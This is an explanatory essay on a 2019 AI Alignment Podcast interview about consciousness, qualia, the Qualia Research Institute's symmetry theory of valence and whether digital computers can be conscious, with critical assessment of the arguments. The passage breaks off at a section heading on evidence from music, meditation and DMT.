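# Mike Johnson and Andrés Gómez Emilsson on consciousness, valence and AI (AI Alignment Podcast, 2019)

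## The interview, the speakers and the terms they use

The Future of Life Institute's *On Consciousness, Qualia, and Meaning with Mike Johnson and Andrés Gómez Emilsson* is an interview of about 87 minutes on the nature of consciousness and its bearing on artificial intelligence. It was released on 23 May 2019 as part of the AI Alignment Podcast, a series on how to make AI systems pursue aims that people would endorse. The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, especially AI. The host, Lucas Perry, spoke with Johnson and Gómez Emilsson, two co-founders of the Qualia Research Institute, a small research group in California. They argue that mathematics can describe any experience exactly, that the symmetry of this description determines how pleasant the experience is, and that people who want to give AI good values should therefore take an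 interest in the science of consciousness.

The speakers begin with the institute's aims, then spend much of the first half on the dispute over whether consciousness depends on the algorithms a system runs or on its physics. They next discuss pleasure and pain, including the symmetry theory and a proposal for measuring pleasantness from brain waves. Perry then asks why pleasure should matter morally, what these ideas mean for AI, and what a person is. In the last few minutes, they discuss whether the universe is closer to heaven or to hell. Johnson guesses heaven, but calls his guess "totally not validated". The published transcript contains mishearings, such as "framing variant" for "frame-invariant", which means staying the same for every observer. Gómez Emilsson posted a copy on his blog with some of these errors corrected.

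### Johnson, Gómez Emilsson and their institute

In 2019 Johnson was the institute's executive director and Gómez Emilsson was a researcher there. Gómez Emilsson, who has a Stanford master's degree in computational psychology and co-founded the Stanford Transhumanist Association, had been writing about consciousness on his blog, Qualia Computing, since 2015. Johnson had posted *Principia Qualia*, the short book that contains the symmetry theory, on his blog, Opentheory, in 2016. According to *History & 2021 Strategy* (Zuckerman, 2021), they and a third founder, Romeo Stevens, incorporated the institute as a nonprofit in December 2018. It was five months old when the episode appeared. Its first three interns arrived that month and its first full-time employee in July, and by January 2021 it had spent a total of about $125,000.

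The institute's aims were ambitious for its budget. Johnson and Gómez Emilsson take experience to be the source of value, though Gómez Emilsson told Perry that some people think what matters is running certain algorithms or achieving goals in the world. If experience is the source of value, then mapping the possible experiences, and above all how good or bad each one feels, is urgent for ethics as well as for science. Johnson compared the present study of consciousness to alchemy and hoped to do for it what chemistry did for alchemy. Zuckerman later listed the programme's goals as a precise mathematical language for consciousness, an understanding of pleasure and pain, and technologies that improve people's lives at scale. The institute also hoped to build a "valence meter", an instrument that would measure how good a person feels without anyone having to ask them.

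In January 2021 Johnson handed over the running of the Qualia Research Institute to Andrew Zuckerman so that he could go back to research (Johnson, 2021, *Introducing Andrew Zuckerman, QRI's New Executive Director*), and for a time he and Gómez Emilsson were its co-directors of research. Johnson had left by June 2023, since the institute's wiki article *PrincipiaQualia* describes the paper he published that month as written after his departure. The institute's page *The Team* now lists him among its past and occasional contributors. His later work includes "vasocomputation", a hypothesis that the muscle cells of blood vessels take part in the brain's computing, and *A Paradigm for AI Consciousness* (2024). The break seems to have been more organisational than intellectual, since the institute still subscribes to the principles of his 2016 book.

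Gómez Emilsson stayed at the institute and is now its president and director of research, according to Closer To Truth, a media project on science and philosophy. In October 2026 he spoke at a conference on models of consciousness in Copenhagen about a retreat the institute had held that summer in Tepoztlán, Mexico. He described the talk in Qualia Computing's *QRI Copenhagen Meetup on October 23rd; and Reflections on Models of Consciousness^7* (2026). Participants at the retreat compared the jhānas, a series of Buddhist meditative states, with the effects of the psychedelic 5-MeO-DMT. He chose these states because they are usually very pleasant and contain very little information, which makes them well suited to looking for a link between symmetry and pleasure. Seven years after the interview, he is still working on the theory he described to Perry.

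### Consciousness, qualia and valence

Johnson told Perry that "consciousness" is an overloaded word. His working definition is "what it feels like to be something", which is close to the wording of Thomas Nagel, the philosopher who asked in 1974 what it is like to be a bat. By this definition, a dreaming person is conscious even though she is not responding to anything around her, and a thermostat is conscious only if being one feels like something. The guests set aside other meanings of the word, such as social awareness.

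Qualia (singular "quale") are the felt qualities of an experience. Someone having breakfast has several at once, such as the bitterness of the coffee, the heat of the cup against their fingers and the sound of the radio. A chemist could list every compound in the coffee without describing how it tastes to the person drinking it.

Gómez Emilsson added several claims to Johnson's definition. He said that consciousness exists and that it has effects. In his view, evolution made use of it because it does some of the brain's computing more efficiently, or more conveniently, than an unconscious process would. He also said that consciousness has unity, meaning that the bitterness, the heat and the radio all belong to a single experience rather than to separate ones occurring side by side. He granted that unity is a strong claim. A reader can accept the definition and still doubt that consciousness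 is unified or that it does any computing. Unity matters later because the guests' case against functionalism draws on it.

Valence is how good or bad an experience feels. The first mouthful of coffee on a cold morning has positive valence, burning your tongue on it has negative valence, and the sight of the kitchen wall has almost none. The guests are "valence realists", meaning they think valence is a real and well-defined property of an experience, regardless of what the person says about it or would prefer. Johnson called it a natural kind, a category that exists in nature and that people discover. Gold is a natural kind, but weeds are not, because what counts as a weed depends on what the gardener wants.

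Gómez Emilsson also distinguishes the *intentional content* of an experience, which is what the experience is about, from its *phenomenal character*, which is how it presents itself. When somebody looks at a chair, the content is that it is a chair, a thing for sitting on, and the character is the brown patch, its edges and its place in the visual field. He thinks that people are often wrong about content, as when they dream or misjudge a stranger, but that nobody can be wrong about the character of an experience while having it. Plenty of philosophers would dispute the second claim. He needs the distinction because he looks for valence in the character of an experience, not in its content.

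### Marr's levels and the abacus

Gómez Emilsson used a scheme from David Marr, a vision scientist whose book on the subject appeared in 1982, to show where he and Johnson disagree with most AI researchers. Marr held that a full account of any information-processing device has to describe it at three levels. Gómez Emilsson gave an abacus as an example.

The computational level describes what a device does, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. An abacus can add, subtract, multiply and divide, and a patient user can also raise numbers to powers with it. Marr's version of this level also covered *why* a device computes what it does. Gómez Emilsson leaves that out and calls the level "computational/behavioral", which makes it easier to match with behaviourism later.

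The algorithmic level concerns the steps a device follows and how it represents what it works on. In an abacus, beads stand for numbers. Suppose each row has ten beads and the user wants to add 7 and 5. She pushes seven beads across in the first row, then three more, which uses up the row. She pushes all ten back, moves one bead across in the row below, and then moves the remaining two across in the first row. The abacus now shows one ten and two units. A pocket calculator gets the same answer by a different procedure, in binary, so knowing that a device can add is not enough to tell which procedure it uses.

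The remaining level, implementation, covers the materials and how they fit together. This abacus has wooden beads on steel wire, but one with glass beads on string could be used to do the same sums by the same steps.

According to Gómez Emilsson, theories of consciousness differ in the level at which they place it. The behaviourists of the 1950s, to the extent that they used the word, placed consciousness at the top level, in how a creature responds to what happens to it. Functionalists place it at the algorithmic level. They hold that two systems running the same algorithms have the same experiences whatever they are made of, so a computer running the algorithms of someone's brain would feel what that person feels. Johnson and Gómez Emilsson place consciousness at the level of implementation. On their view, the computer might feel something else, or nothing, because a chip is physically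 very different from a brain. Johnson summarised the question as whether to pay attention to "bits or atoms".

On its wiki, the Qualia Research Institute makes the same claim more precisely, stating that no general method can shorten a system's physical description without losing information about its consciousness. Someone who cares only about an abacus's arithmetic can record the bead positions and ignore the grain of the wood. With a brain, the institute holds, no one can assume that the omitted details made no difference to how it felt.

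In the interview, "functionalism" has a narrower meaning than in philosophy textbooks. Philosophers usually use it for the view that mental states are defined by their causal roles, so that pain is whatever state tends to be caused by injury and leads to wincing, complaint and a wish for it to stop. That definition doesn't mention algorithms, but Johnson spoke of functionalism and computationalism together, and he argued against the view that the roles that matter are steps in a computation.

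### Two meanings of physicalism

The guests call their position physicalism. Perry questioned the label, asking whether functionalists aren't physicalists too. Gómez Emilsson answered that the word has two senses. In the ordinary sense, physicalism is the claim that the laws of physics, or of some future physics, completely describe how matter and energy in the universe behave. In the other sense, it is a claim about consciousness and a rival to functionalism.

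Most functionalists accept physicalism in the ordinary sense. An algorithm always runs on some piece of matter, and their theory doesn't require souls or forces unknown to physics. But they deny that changing the matter would change the experience if the algorithm's steps stayed the same. The institute's wiki now uses "physicalism" alone for the claim about the laws of physics and discusses the guests' distinctive view under "Implementation vs. Function". "Physicalism about consciousness" is a safer name for that view.

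Both guests also hold views about what the physical world is, which go well beyond Marr's levels. Johnson likes dual-aspect monism, the view that matter and experience are two sides of one reality and neither produces the other. Gómez Emilsson used the phrase "non-materialist physicalist idealism", which he credits to the philosopher David Pearce. On this view, the equations of physics correctly describe how the world behaves, and everything they describe, including quantum fields, is made of experience. Johnson said that he and Gómez Emilsson differ a little here. Physicalism about consciousness does not depend on either doctrine. The philosopher John Searle, for example, thought that consciousness depends on the biology of the brain and that running the right program is not enough, but he did not attribute experience to quantum fields.

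### Functionalists, illusionists and the people who work on AI

Functionalists disagree about whether qualia exist. Many think they do, and that the pain of a burn, for example, is a certain kind of information processing. Illusionists think qualia don't exist. On their account, the brain keeps a simplified model of its own activity, in which that activity seems to have private qualities that no description could capture. They think that once science explains why it seems this way, there is nothing left to explain. Illusionists still say that a burn hurts, but they reject the theory that the hurting involves such private qualities.

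Perry asked whether functionalists and illusionists should be distinguished. Johnson agreed that there is a line between them but doubted that it holds up under scrutiny. He said that consciousness is either real in some fundamental sense or a "leaky abstraction", a programmer's term for a convenient simplification that breaks down when the underlying details show through. He thinks functionalism leads towards the second view, and he named Brian Tomasik, a writer on the ethics of suffering, as someone who followed the reasoning until he had explained consciousness away. The institute's wiki is blunter and classifies almost any definition on which consciousness is not fundamental as illusionism. That would include the many functionalists who say that pain is real and is a computation. Few of them would accept the label, and it is fairer to reserve it for people who deny that qualia exist.

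When Perry asked for the best arguments in favour of qualia, he said that most people in AI alignment, as far as he could tell, either try to explain consciousness away, call it an illusion, or are anti-realists about qualia. He cited no survey. Johnson had a similar impression and placed "a lot of AI researchers" with the functionalists. These views matter for alignment because researchers also have to decide which values an AI should have, a problem Zuckerman lists among those that a science of valence could help with. Johnson and Gómez Emilsson believe that experience is the source of value. If they are right, and Perry's impression is accurate, most people in the field doubt that the source of value exists.

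## Qualia formalism and the argument against functionalism

If experience depends on what a system is physically made of, a theory of consciousness has to connect physics with feeling. Johnson and Gómez Emilsson think the connection is mathematical. Qualia formalism, as the Qualia Research Institute quotes it from *Principia Qualia*, is the claim that for any conscious experience there exists a mathematical object "isomorphic to its phenomenology". Two structures are isomorphic when you can pair off their parts so that every relation within one holds between the matching parts of the other. The London Underground map matches the real network in the order of the stations but not in the distances between them, whereas the object Johnson has in mind would capture every feature of the experience.

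Gómez Emilsson told Perry that colours, for example, form a three-dimensional space in which each shade is a point and similar shades lie close together. Smell might need a far more complicated space. The mathematical object for a whole experience would have to cover the colours, smells, sounds and everything else present at that moment, and how they fit together.

Other researchers also use mathematics in this way. Kleiner (2024) describes a recent interest in using mathematical spaces to go beyond verbal reports, which capture only part of what an experience is like. But a scientist can use such a space as a rough model without believing that an exact one exists. The Qualia Research Institute does believe that an exact one exists, and its *The Symmetry Theory of Valence 2020 Overview* describes qualia formalism as the one thing the institute is "married to".

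One worry is that structure may not be enough to determine what an experience is like. *A review of Principia Qualia* finds formalism broadly plausible but at odds with the philosopher David Chalmers's view of qualia, in which only the person seeing red can assess its redness. Suppose that red things look to one person the way green things look to another, and so on round the colour wheel, with every similarity and difference between colours intact. The same mathematical object would describe both people's experiences, even though they differ. A formalist can answer that human colour space is too asymmetrical to allow such a swap. That may be true, but someone would have to show the same for every other kind of quale.

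Johnson also defined "real" for Perry as meaning that something exists in the universe and mathematics can describe it exactly. Under this definition, realism about consciousness requires formalism. A functionalist who thinks that pain is real but, like life, lacks sharp boundaries has no reason to accept the definition.

### Integrated information theory and the eight sub-problems

Johnson took the goal of finding an exact mathematical object from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. Tononi starts with features that he thinks every experience has. *Breaking Down the Problem of Consciousness*, a post on Gómez Emilsson's blog, lists them as existence, composition, information, unity and borders. An experience has borders in that it contains certain things and excludes everything else. Tononi turns these features into requirements on physical systems, and from them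 he calculates a number, Φ ("phi"), that is meant to measure how conscious a system is. Roughly, Φ is high when the system as a whole does more than its parts would do without the links between them. The theory remains prominent, although Phillips and Tsuchiya (2024), in *Towards a (meta-)mathematical theory of consciousness*, note that researchers have reached no consensus on any theory of consciousness.

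Johnson kept the goal but not the specific mathematics. *Principia Qualia* lists several objections to the mathematics. Nobody has formally derived Φ from the requirements, and the formula has changed with each revision. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that an expander graph, a simple kind of well-connected network, would score far higher than a human brain. It is also unclear which connections the formula should include. Johnson took these problems as reasons to improve the mathematics, but they could also be reasons to doubt the goal, since under the best-developed attempt to reach it, some very simple networks count as more conscious than people.

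He then divided the problem of consciousness into eight sub-problems. He claimed that a full theory has to solve all of them, and that solving all of them may be enough.

| Group | Sub-problem | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphysics | Reality mapping | Which basic terms (particles, fields, computations) map unambiguously onto reality? |
| Metaphysics | Substrate | Which of the things those terms describe contribute to consciousness? |
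| Mathematics | Boundary (binding) | Where does one conscious system end and another begin? |
| Mathematics | Scale | How do tiny, fast physical events relate to the much larger and slower scale of experience? |
| Mathematics | Topology of information | How does one rearrange the information inside the boundary into an object that matches the experience? |
| Mathematics | State space | In what mathematical space do all such objects lie? |
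| Interpretation | Vocabulary | How can people talk about experience in terms that follow its real divisions? |
| Interpretation | Translation | Which feature of the object corresponds to which feature of the experience? |

None of the eight problems had an established solution in 2019. The guests had chosen physics as their starting point for reality mapping, a choice others can reject. Johnson told Perry that the substrate question was unanswered, with electrons, electromagnetic fields and quarks all candidates. *Principia Qualia* goes on to discuss valence without solving the problems it has just listed, as its reviewer complains. Its symmetry hypothesis would supply one entry in the translation table, but nobody yet knows how to construct the object to which that entry would apply.

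### The bag of popcorn

The guests' main argument against functionalism is that it could never meet this standard, even in principle. Johnson had made the case in *Against Functionalism* (2017), an essay about the Foundational Research Institute, a Berlin group that studied how to reduce suffering. Its co-founder Brian Tomasik had written at length in defence of a functionalist view. With what the guests added in the interview, the argument goes like this:

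1. A theory of consciousness must say which experiences, if any, a given physical system is having.
2. According to functionalism, a system's experiences depend on which algorithms it runs.
3. No objective fact settles which algorithms a physical system runs, or where the system ends.
4. So functionalism cannot say which experiences a system is having.

Johnson's example is a bag of popcorn. When someone shakes the bag, the kernels pass through a long series of arrangements. A computer simulation of someone in agony is also a series of states, so one could pair the first arrangement of the kernels with the first state of the simulation, the second with the second, and so on to the end. Under this interpretation, shaking the bag runs the simulation, but a different pairing would make the same shake a game of chess. Johnson thinks a functionalist has to answer both yes and no when asked whether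 the shaking tortured anyone. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had made a similar argument about a rock, and Searle about a wall.

Johnson supports the example with a 2005 paper by Gordon McCabe on simulated universes. McCabe notes that many electrical states of a memory chip count as the same string of bits, and that the string stands for a number only under some convention. The string 11111111, for instance, means 255 under one common convention and −1 under another. He is right that nothing in the chip makes it mean 255. But the fact that many electrical states count as one string proves little. Many arrangements of molecules have the same temperature, and that doesn't make temperature a matter of interpretation.

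### Replies from complexity and from what might have happened

David Manheim, in *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, replies that the whole numbers could be interpreted as running a computation just as well as the popcorn could. If 1 is paired with the first step of any computation, 2 with the second, and so on, the numbers can be said to have run it. But whoever writes that mapping must already know every step, so the computing was done elsewhere first. With a real computer, the mapping is short (these voltages are a 1, those are a 0) and works for any program. Manheim's test is whether the mapping is simple compared with the computation.

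A commenter objected that writing the dictionary doesn't change the popcorn. If a certain series of states is enough for suffering, the bag suffers whether or not anyone has written the dictionary, just as a brain doesn't need an interpreter. This is a problem for functionalists who count every series that some dictionary could match, and Manheim's test gives them a reason to stop. Another commenter said that ruling out some interpretations is far from finding the correct one, and Manheim conceded that "refuting" was perhaps too strong. Manheim also argued that a mapping for every possible program would require solving the halting problem (telling in advance whether any given program will stop), which Alan Turing proved impossible. This argument is weaker because Johnson needs a mapping for only one program.

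Functionalists can also reply that an algorithm specifies what a system would have done with other inputs. A calculator that has just added 7 and 5 would have shown 9 if someone had typed 7 and 2 instead. But the dictionary would not work if the bag had been shaken slightly differently.

Gómez Emilsson answered this with a thought experiment. A person eats ice cream in a park while a machine somewhere runs the same algorithms as the person's brain. At one moment, the machine's part in the experience happens to be a metal ball rolling in a straight line and touching nothing else. If much of the machine were broken, the ball would roll exactly as before, but the machine would no longer respond correctly to other inputs, so it would no longer run the algorithm. A functionalist can say that the experience of ice cream vanished when parts that weren't doing anything were broken, or that the ball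 was enough for the experience. In the second case, it doesn't matter what the machine would have done with other inputs, and the popcorn objection applies again.

The first of these answers is less strange than it sounds, because what an object would do is often a physical fact about it. A fuse, for example, protects a house even if it never blows. Integrated information theory has a similar consequence, since a silent neuron contributes to an experience if it could have fired, but not if it is disabled. The example also assumes a permissive kind of functionalism. A functionalist who requires a working part for each neuron will deny that a single rolling ball matches a brain at any moment. The remaining difficulty is deciding which parts belong to the machine, which has to be settled before anyone can list what it would have done.

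### What functionalists can deny

Functionalists disagree about how much algorithms matter. According to Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, the dominant view is that a mind depends on the brain's organisation down to the wiring between neurons. Pelczar himself thinks that only the relation between the brain's inputs and outputs matters. If an enormous spreadsheet replaced your brain and looked up the right response to every pattern of signals from your senses, you would behave as before. The spreadsheet system would have a mind on Pelczar's view, but might not on the dominant view. Both views are about physical parts, such as sensory and motor neurons, and which neuron excites which is not a matter of interpretation. The popcorn example is therefore a much weaker objection to them than to the view that any system running the right program has the right experience.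 Functionalists who hold either view still have to explain how much physical detail counts.

Tomasik rejects the demand for an exact answer. As Johnson quotes him, he thinks that kinds of consciousness are kinds of computation, seen from their own perspective, and that "consciousness", like "life", is a loose word for many processes. He grants that "the computation that this physical system is implementing" has no objective meaning, and concludes that consciousness is partly "up to us to define".

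Johnson replied that disagreements about suffering would then have no resolution. Tomasik believes that animals suffer a great deal, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who also thinks of minds as computations, is confident that they aren't conscious. If no fact could settle the matter, a group devoted to reducing suffering would have a serious problem, but that doesn't show that the theory is false. Johnson also argued that you can care about something only in proportion to how objectively you can define it. This is hard to believe, since people cared about pain long before anyone could define it.

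Tomasik had told Johnson that some interpretations of a physical system are more "natural" than others. Johnson agreed and urged the institute to develop the idea. This was a large concession, because a precise account of natural interpretations, perhaps starting from Manheim's test, would undercut the claim that there is no fact about which algorithm a system runs.

### The boundary problem for physicalists

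Johnson told Perry that a physical theory would give a clear answer about the popcorn. Such a theory would have to specify where a conscious system ends, which the guests couldn't do. The binding problem is how billions of separate neurons contribute to a single experience. The boundary problem is why that experience stops where it does, so that two people who put their heads together don't share an experience. Johnson called the problems "two sides of the same coin". Perry doubted that experience is as unified as it seems, and Gómez Emilsson answered that anyone can attend to two spots in their visual field at once.

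Gómez Emilsson objected that, under functionalism, nothing settles whether a thousand atoms or a million belong to one algorithm. Physicalists face much the same question. The electromagnetic field, one of their favourite candidates for the substrate of consciousness, extends beyond the skull and weakens with distance but has no edge.

He later proposed an answer with Chris Percy in *Don't forget the boundary problem!* (2023). It relies on topology, the study of features that survive bending and stretching, such as whether a loop is closed. They suggest that the brain's electromagnetic field can close off into separate pockets. An advantage of this proposal is that the pockets' edges would be objective, since they would not depend on who is looking. In *The View From My Topological Pocket* (2023), Gómez Emilsson calls it a "tentative solution" and warns that his explanation is not a bulletproof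 argument. To support the proposal, experimenters would need to find pockets of a suitable size that come and go with consciousness. Without such evidence, the boundary problem counts against physicalism about consciousness nearly as much as it does against functionalism.

### Occam's razor and the electromagnetism analogy

Perry, speaking for the functionalist, appealed to Occam's razor and asked why we should add a "spooky" property to a world that science is explaining without it. One answer is Johnson's dual-aspect monism, which adds no such property because it holds that matter and experience are two aspects of the same thing.

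Johnson considered predictive power his strongest argument, though. People once knew static, lightning and magnetic stones as separate curiosities, and a sceptic could reasonably have doubted that they were deeply connected until physicists found the laws of electromagnetism. Johnson said that if a functionalist explanation of a system took ten terabytes, and three equations about consciousness explained it equally well, this wouldn't prove that consciousness has a deep structure, but it would strongly suggest it.

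It would, but in 2019 there were no such equations. There are also cases that went the other way, as when biologists looked for a vital force in living things and found a collection of chemical processes instead. Johnson knew this example, and in 2017 he had asked for a study of which puzzling phenomena had turned out to be collections of different processes and which had turned out to have a common basis. We can't tell from the analogy alone which kind consciousness is.

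A commenter named Matthew challenged Johnson on this in an online forum later in 2019. Matthew distinguished disputes about what will happen from disputes about how to interpret it, such as the dispute between interpretations of quantum mechanics that predict the same results. He wrote that even if the institute's predictions came true, he could keep the mathematics and leave out the qualia. He argued that physicists had brought magnetism into their theories by adding more mathematics, whereas Johnson was adding mental properties to matter.

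Johnson agreed that a functionalist could remove qualia from the predictions and still use the predictions. But he said a functionalist couldn't copy the "generator", the way of thinking that had produced them. Matthew thought the mathematics was the generator. Matthew seems right about the logic, because equations that predict what people report about their pleasure would do so whether or not qualia exist. Johnson has a point about how research works, since a false or unnecessary belief can still lead someone to a discovery. But that is a reason to let people work with the idea of qualia, which Matthew could accept without believing that qualia exist.

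### Whether digital computers can be conscious

The guests also compared two computers made of water to explain why they think the material matters to a computation. The first moves water between buckets to represent the steps of a program, so the water is incidental. The second adds waves together in buckets of different shapes, and the physics of water determines which computations it does well. They think the brain is more like the second.

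Gómez Emilsson later argued in *Digital Sentience Requires Solving the Boundary Problem* (2022) that digital computers will remain unconscious until they compute with physical fields that have well-defined topological boundaries. He had posted the essay on his blog a day earlier as *Digital Computers Will Remain Unconscious Until They Recruit Physical Fields* (2022), noting that he had written it off the top of his head after a decade of thought. The essay's opening makes a narrower claim than its title, ruling out only experience that is more than "computationally trivial" in vast classes of computing systems. In *Costs of Embodiment*, he adds that a machine can copy a brain's inputs and outputs without copying the causal structure inside it.

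Physicalism about consciousness doesn't lead to this conclusion by itself, because a chip is also a physical object with its own electromagnetic fields. *If digital computers are conscious* also favours physicalist theories for their simplicity, but allows that digital hardware may be conscious regardless of the software it runs. Gómez Emilsson can exclude the chip only if his answer to the boundary problem is right.

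Some recent work supports his doubts about digital machines. *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits* (2025) presents Johnjoe McFadden's theory that the brain is a hybrid, in which neurons compute digitally without consciousness and also generate an electromagnetic field that computes differently. A theory of "biological computation", covered in Neuroscience News' *Consciousness May Require a New Kind of Computation*, holds that brains mix discrete and continuous processes so closely that no algorithm can be separated from the tissue. *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025), a commentary on the theory, gives the theory's slogan as "the algorithm is the substrate". This is a case against digital consciousness that still treats consciousness as a kind of computing, so it doesn't depend on Johnson's popcorn argument. The philosopher Ned Block goes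 further and holds that biology contributes something non-functional that is necessary for consciousness.

Pelczar, by contrast, argues that people are closer than they realise to building conscious machines. He uses a version of a thought experiment by Chalmers. In the best-known version, a person's neurons are replaced one by one with chips that do the same job. The person keeps saying that nothing has changed, and it seems odd that consciousness could fade without their noticing. Euan McLean, in *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness*, answers that someone who doubts functionalism needn't trust what the half-silicon person says. Neurons also exchange chemicals in intricate ways, so a chip that did everything a neuron does might have to be a neuron. McLean's confidence in computational functionalism has fallen from about 80% to about 30%, but he still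 thinks conscious AI is possible, because whatever produces consciousness might also occur in machines.

*The Actor Framework for artificial consciousness* (2025) points out that the right way to treat a computer would depend heavily on whether consciousness belonged to single logic gates, to programs or to the processor as a physical object. It would also depend on what made the computer's experiences good or bad.

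## The symmetry theory of valence and how it could be tested

Johnson thinks the same property makes an experience good or bad in every conscious being, whether a person, a bat or a machine. If a mathematical object exactly matches each experience, as qualia formalism claims, some property of that object must correspond to how pleasant the experience is. *Principia Qualia* (Johnson, 2016) proposes that this property is symmetry. A shape is symmetrical if you can turn or flip it and get the same shape back. There are eight ways to do this with a square (counting leaving it alone), four with a non-square rectangle, and infinitely many with a circle. On Johnson's theory, the object for a blissful experience is more like the circle.

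*Symmetry Theory of Valence*, an article on the Qualia Research Institute's wiki, describes the link between valence and symmetry as a law of nature that holds for all conscious systems. Johnson means that valence *is* symmetry, in the way that water is H₂O. This is much stronger than saying that happy people tend to have orderly brains. Finding that pattern in nine people out of ten would be a useful result, but a single exception would refute Johnson's theory.

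He reached this idea by reasoning that valence belongs to an experience as a whole, that its mathematical counterpart is probably simple, and that clues from music, neuroscience and physics point towards order and elegance. He admitted that these constraints were too weak for anyone to deduce the answer from them.

### A screech, a hiss and bliss without content

In the interview, Gómez Emilsson began with the horrible screech of trains on BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system. He said evolution can explain why a scream makes us anxious, but our ancestors never heard a train. He took this as a hint that the pattern of an experience can make it unpleasant.

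But evolution can prepare us for a sound our ancestors never heard, if it resembles one they did hear. A baby's cry is a good candidate. In his 2020 overview for the Qualia Research Institute, Gómez Emilsson said that a cry is about as dissonant as a human sound gets, and that there are good evolutionary reasons for this, since it has to be hard to ignore. Perhaps the train's screech sets off the same response. The screech shows that a sound can be unpleasant without meaning anything bad, but not that asymmetry is the cause.

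His story about a microphone has a similar limit. The audience at a neuroscience talk grew irritable, and nobody knew why. Then an organiser fixed a faint hiss in the sound system, and everyone felt better. People can clearly be wrong about why they feel bad, but a hiss is close to pure noise, and the theory links noise in an experience to feeling neither good nor bad. Gómez Emilsson could reply that the hiss produced dissonance once it reached the brain, though nobody measured that.

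The bliss that people report in meditation and on psychedelics is better evidence. It can be intense even when the person isn't achieving a goal or thinking about anything, so it is hard to explain pleasure as the satisfaction of getting what you want. The Buddhist jhānas, which are blissful and simple, fit the symmetry theory, but they also fit the idea that bliss comes from the absence of desire, or from a brain that has stopped making prediction errors.

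Johnson also argued by elimination. If someone says that pleasure is activity in the brain's pleasure centres, he asks what makes them pleasure centres. But one can also ask what makes symmetry pleasant, and he has to answer that an identity needs no further explanation. Defenders of other theories can give the same answer, so the theories have to be judged by their predictions.

The Qualia Research Institute has a good testable hypothesis that pleasure centres act as tuning knobs, helping the whole brain synchronise. If so, stimulating them should stop feeling good when something blocks the synchrony, and large-scale harmony should feel good even when the pleasure centres are suppressed.

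### From a brain scan to a measure of bliss

Nobody can construct the mathematical object for an experience, so the institute needed something measurable to stand in for it. Gómez Emilsson found it in the work of Selen Atasoy, a neuroscientist who had developed a way to describe brain activity as a mixture of natural wave patterns, called connectome harmonics. He presented his proposal, the consonance-dissonance-noise signature, in a talk in June 2017, which he summarised in *Quantifying Bliss*. It works like this:

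1. Map the brain's wiring. Vohryzek, Luppi and colleagues (2025), in *N,N-dimethyltryptamine effects on connectome harmonics, subjective experience and comparative psychedelic experiences*, used 20,484 points on the surface of the brain, with links between neighbours and along the long fibres that join distant regions.
2. Compute the harmonics. A matrix called the Laplacian compares each point with the points it is linked to, and its eigenvectors are the harmonics. In one of the lowest, one hemisphere is active while the other is quiet. The highest are fine patterns of thin stripes.
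3. Scan the person and find how much of each harmonic is present at each moment, much as you might work out which piano keys someone is holding down.
4. Count as noise whatever activity the harmonics can't account for.
5. Take every pair of active harmonics, calculate how dissonant the two are with each other, and add up the results.
6. Subtract this dissonance from all the interactions there could have been. What remains is consonance.

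The output is three spectra that show how much consonance, dissonance and noise there is at each frequency. Two people could then be equally happy in different ways, one with consonance among the low harmonics and the other among the high ones.

Two of these steps need more work. A full set of harmonics can reproduce any pattern of activity exactly, leaving no noise, so the amount of noise depends on how many harmonics the analyst keeps. And because consonance is defined as whatever is left over, two unrelated harmonics count as consonant.

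Gómez Emilsson published his predictions before anyone had tested them, so that he could say either "called it!" or "at least I tried". He expected consonance to rise with pleasure, dissonance with suffering, and noise with emotional numbness. He also predicted the effects of several kinds of drug:

| Drug | Consonance | Dissonance | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychedelics | High at all frequencies | High at all frequencies | Low |
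| MDMA | High at high frequencies | Low | Low |
| SSRI antidepressants, aspirin and other drugs he thought blunt emotion | Reduced | Reduced | Increased |
| Opioids, at euphoric doses | Increased at low frequencies | Reduced, especially at high frequencies | Slightly increased |
| Stimulants | Increased at medium and high frequencies | Little changed | Reduced |

### What Sethares's formula measures

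For the dissonance of a pair, the guests looked to music. In the interview they cited William Sethares, who worked out how to calculate the dissonance between two notes. For two pure tones of equal loudness, his formula is

d = exp(−3.5 s D) − exp(−5.75 s D), where s = 0.24 / (0.0207 f + 18.96).

Here D is the gap between the tones in hertz (cycles per second) and f is the frequency of the lower one. For the A that orchestras tune to, at 440 hertz, s is about 0.00855. The note a semitone above is 26 hertz higher, so d is 0.457 − 0.276, or about 0.18, which is almost the largest value the formula can give. The note a fifth above is 220 hertz higher, so d is only about 0.001. Real notes contain many pure tones, so the dissonance of a chord is the sum of d for every pair of tones, allowing for loudness.

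The formula's constants come from hearing. The ear has trouble separating two tones a semitone apart, and as the tones drift in and out of step they produce a rapid wobble called beating. The formula describes how unpleasant listeners find this wobble.

Nobody knows the right constants for applying the dissonance formula to brain harmonics, and the ones for hearing give absurd results at brain-rhythm frequencies. With those constants, the formula gives a dissonance of about 0.11 for rhythms of 5.6 and 11.2 hertz, which are an octave apart, but only about 0.01 for 5.6 and 6 hertz, which ought to clash. Gómez Emilsson didn't propose using these constants. He expected a "critical window" within which two harmonics clash, but until someone measures its width, a researcher could choose whichever width gives the desired results.

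### Frequencies in space and frequencies in time

A more basic problem is that connectome harmonics don't have frequencies in the musical sense. Vohryzek and colleagues explain that an ordinary Fourier transform splits a signal into frequencies in time, whereas connectome harmonics split brain activity into frequencies in space. A high harmonic is a finely detailed pattern, but it doesn't necessarily change quickly.

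Two tones beat because one vibrates slightly faster than the other, so they keep falling out of step. Two brain patterns with slightly different stripe widths beat only if they also oscillate at slightly different speeds. On a violin string, spatial and temporal frequency are linked because shorter waves vibrate faster. The signature needs a similar rule for the brain. *Quantifying Bliss* proposes comparing harmonics by how close they are in both spatial and temporal frequency, but it doesn't give a rule linking the two.

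Functional MRI makes this harder because it tracks blood oxygen, which changes slowly. Vohryzek and colleagues took an image every two seconds and kept only fluctuations slower than about one cycle every 12 seconds, so their data can't show whether two rhythms at 5 and 6 hertz are clashing. A researcher could still calculate a "dissonance" from the spatial frequencies alone, and it might predict how people feel, but the analogy with music would no longer be a reason to expect it to.

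### Evidence from music, meditation and DMT

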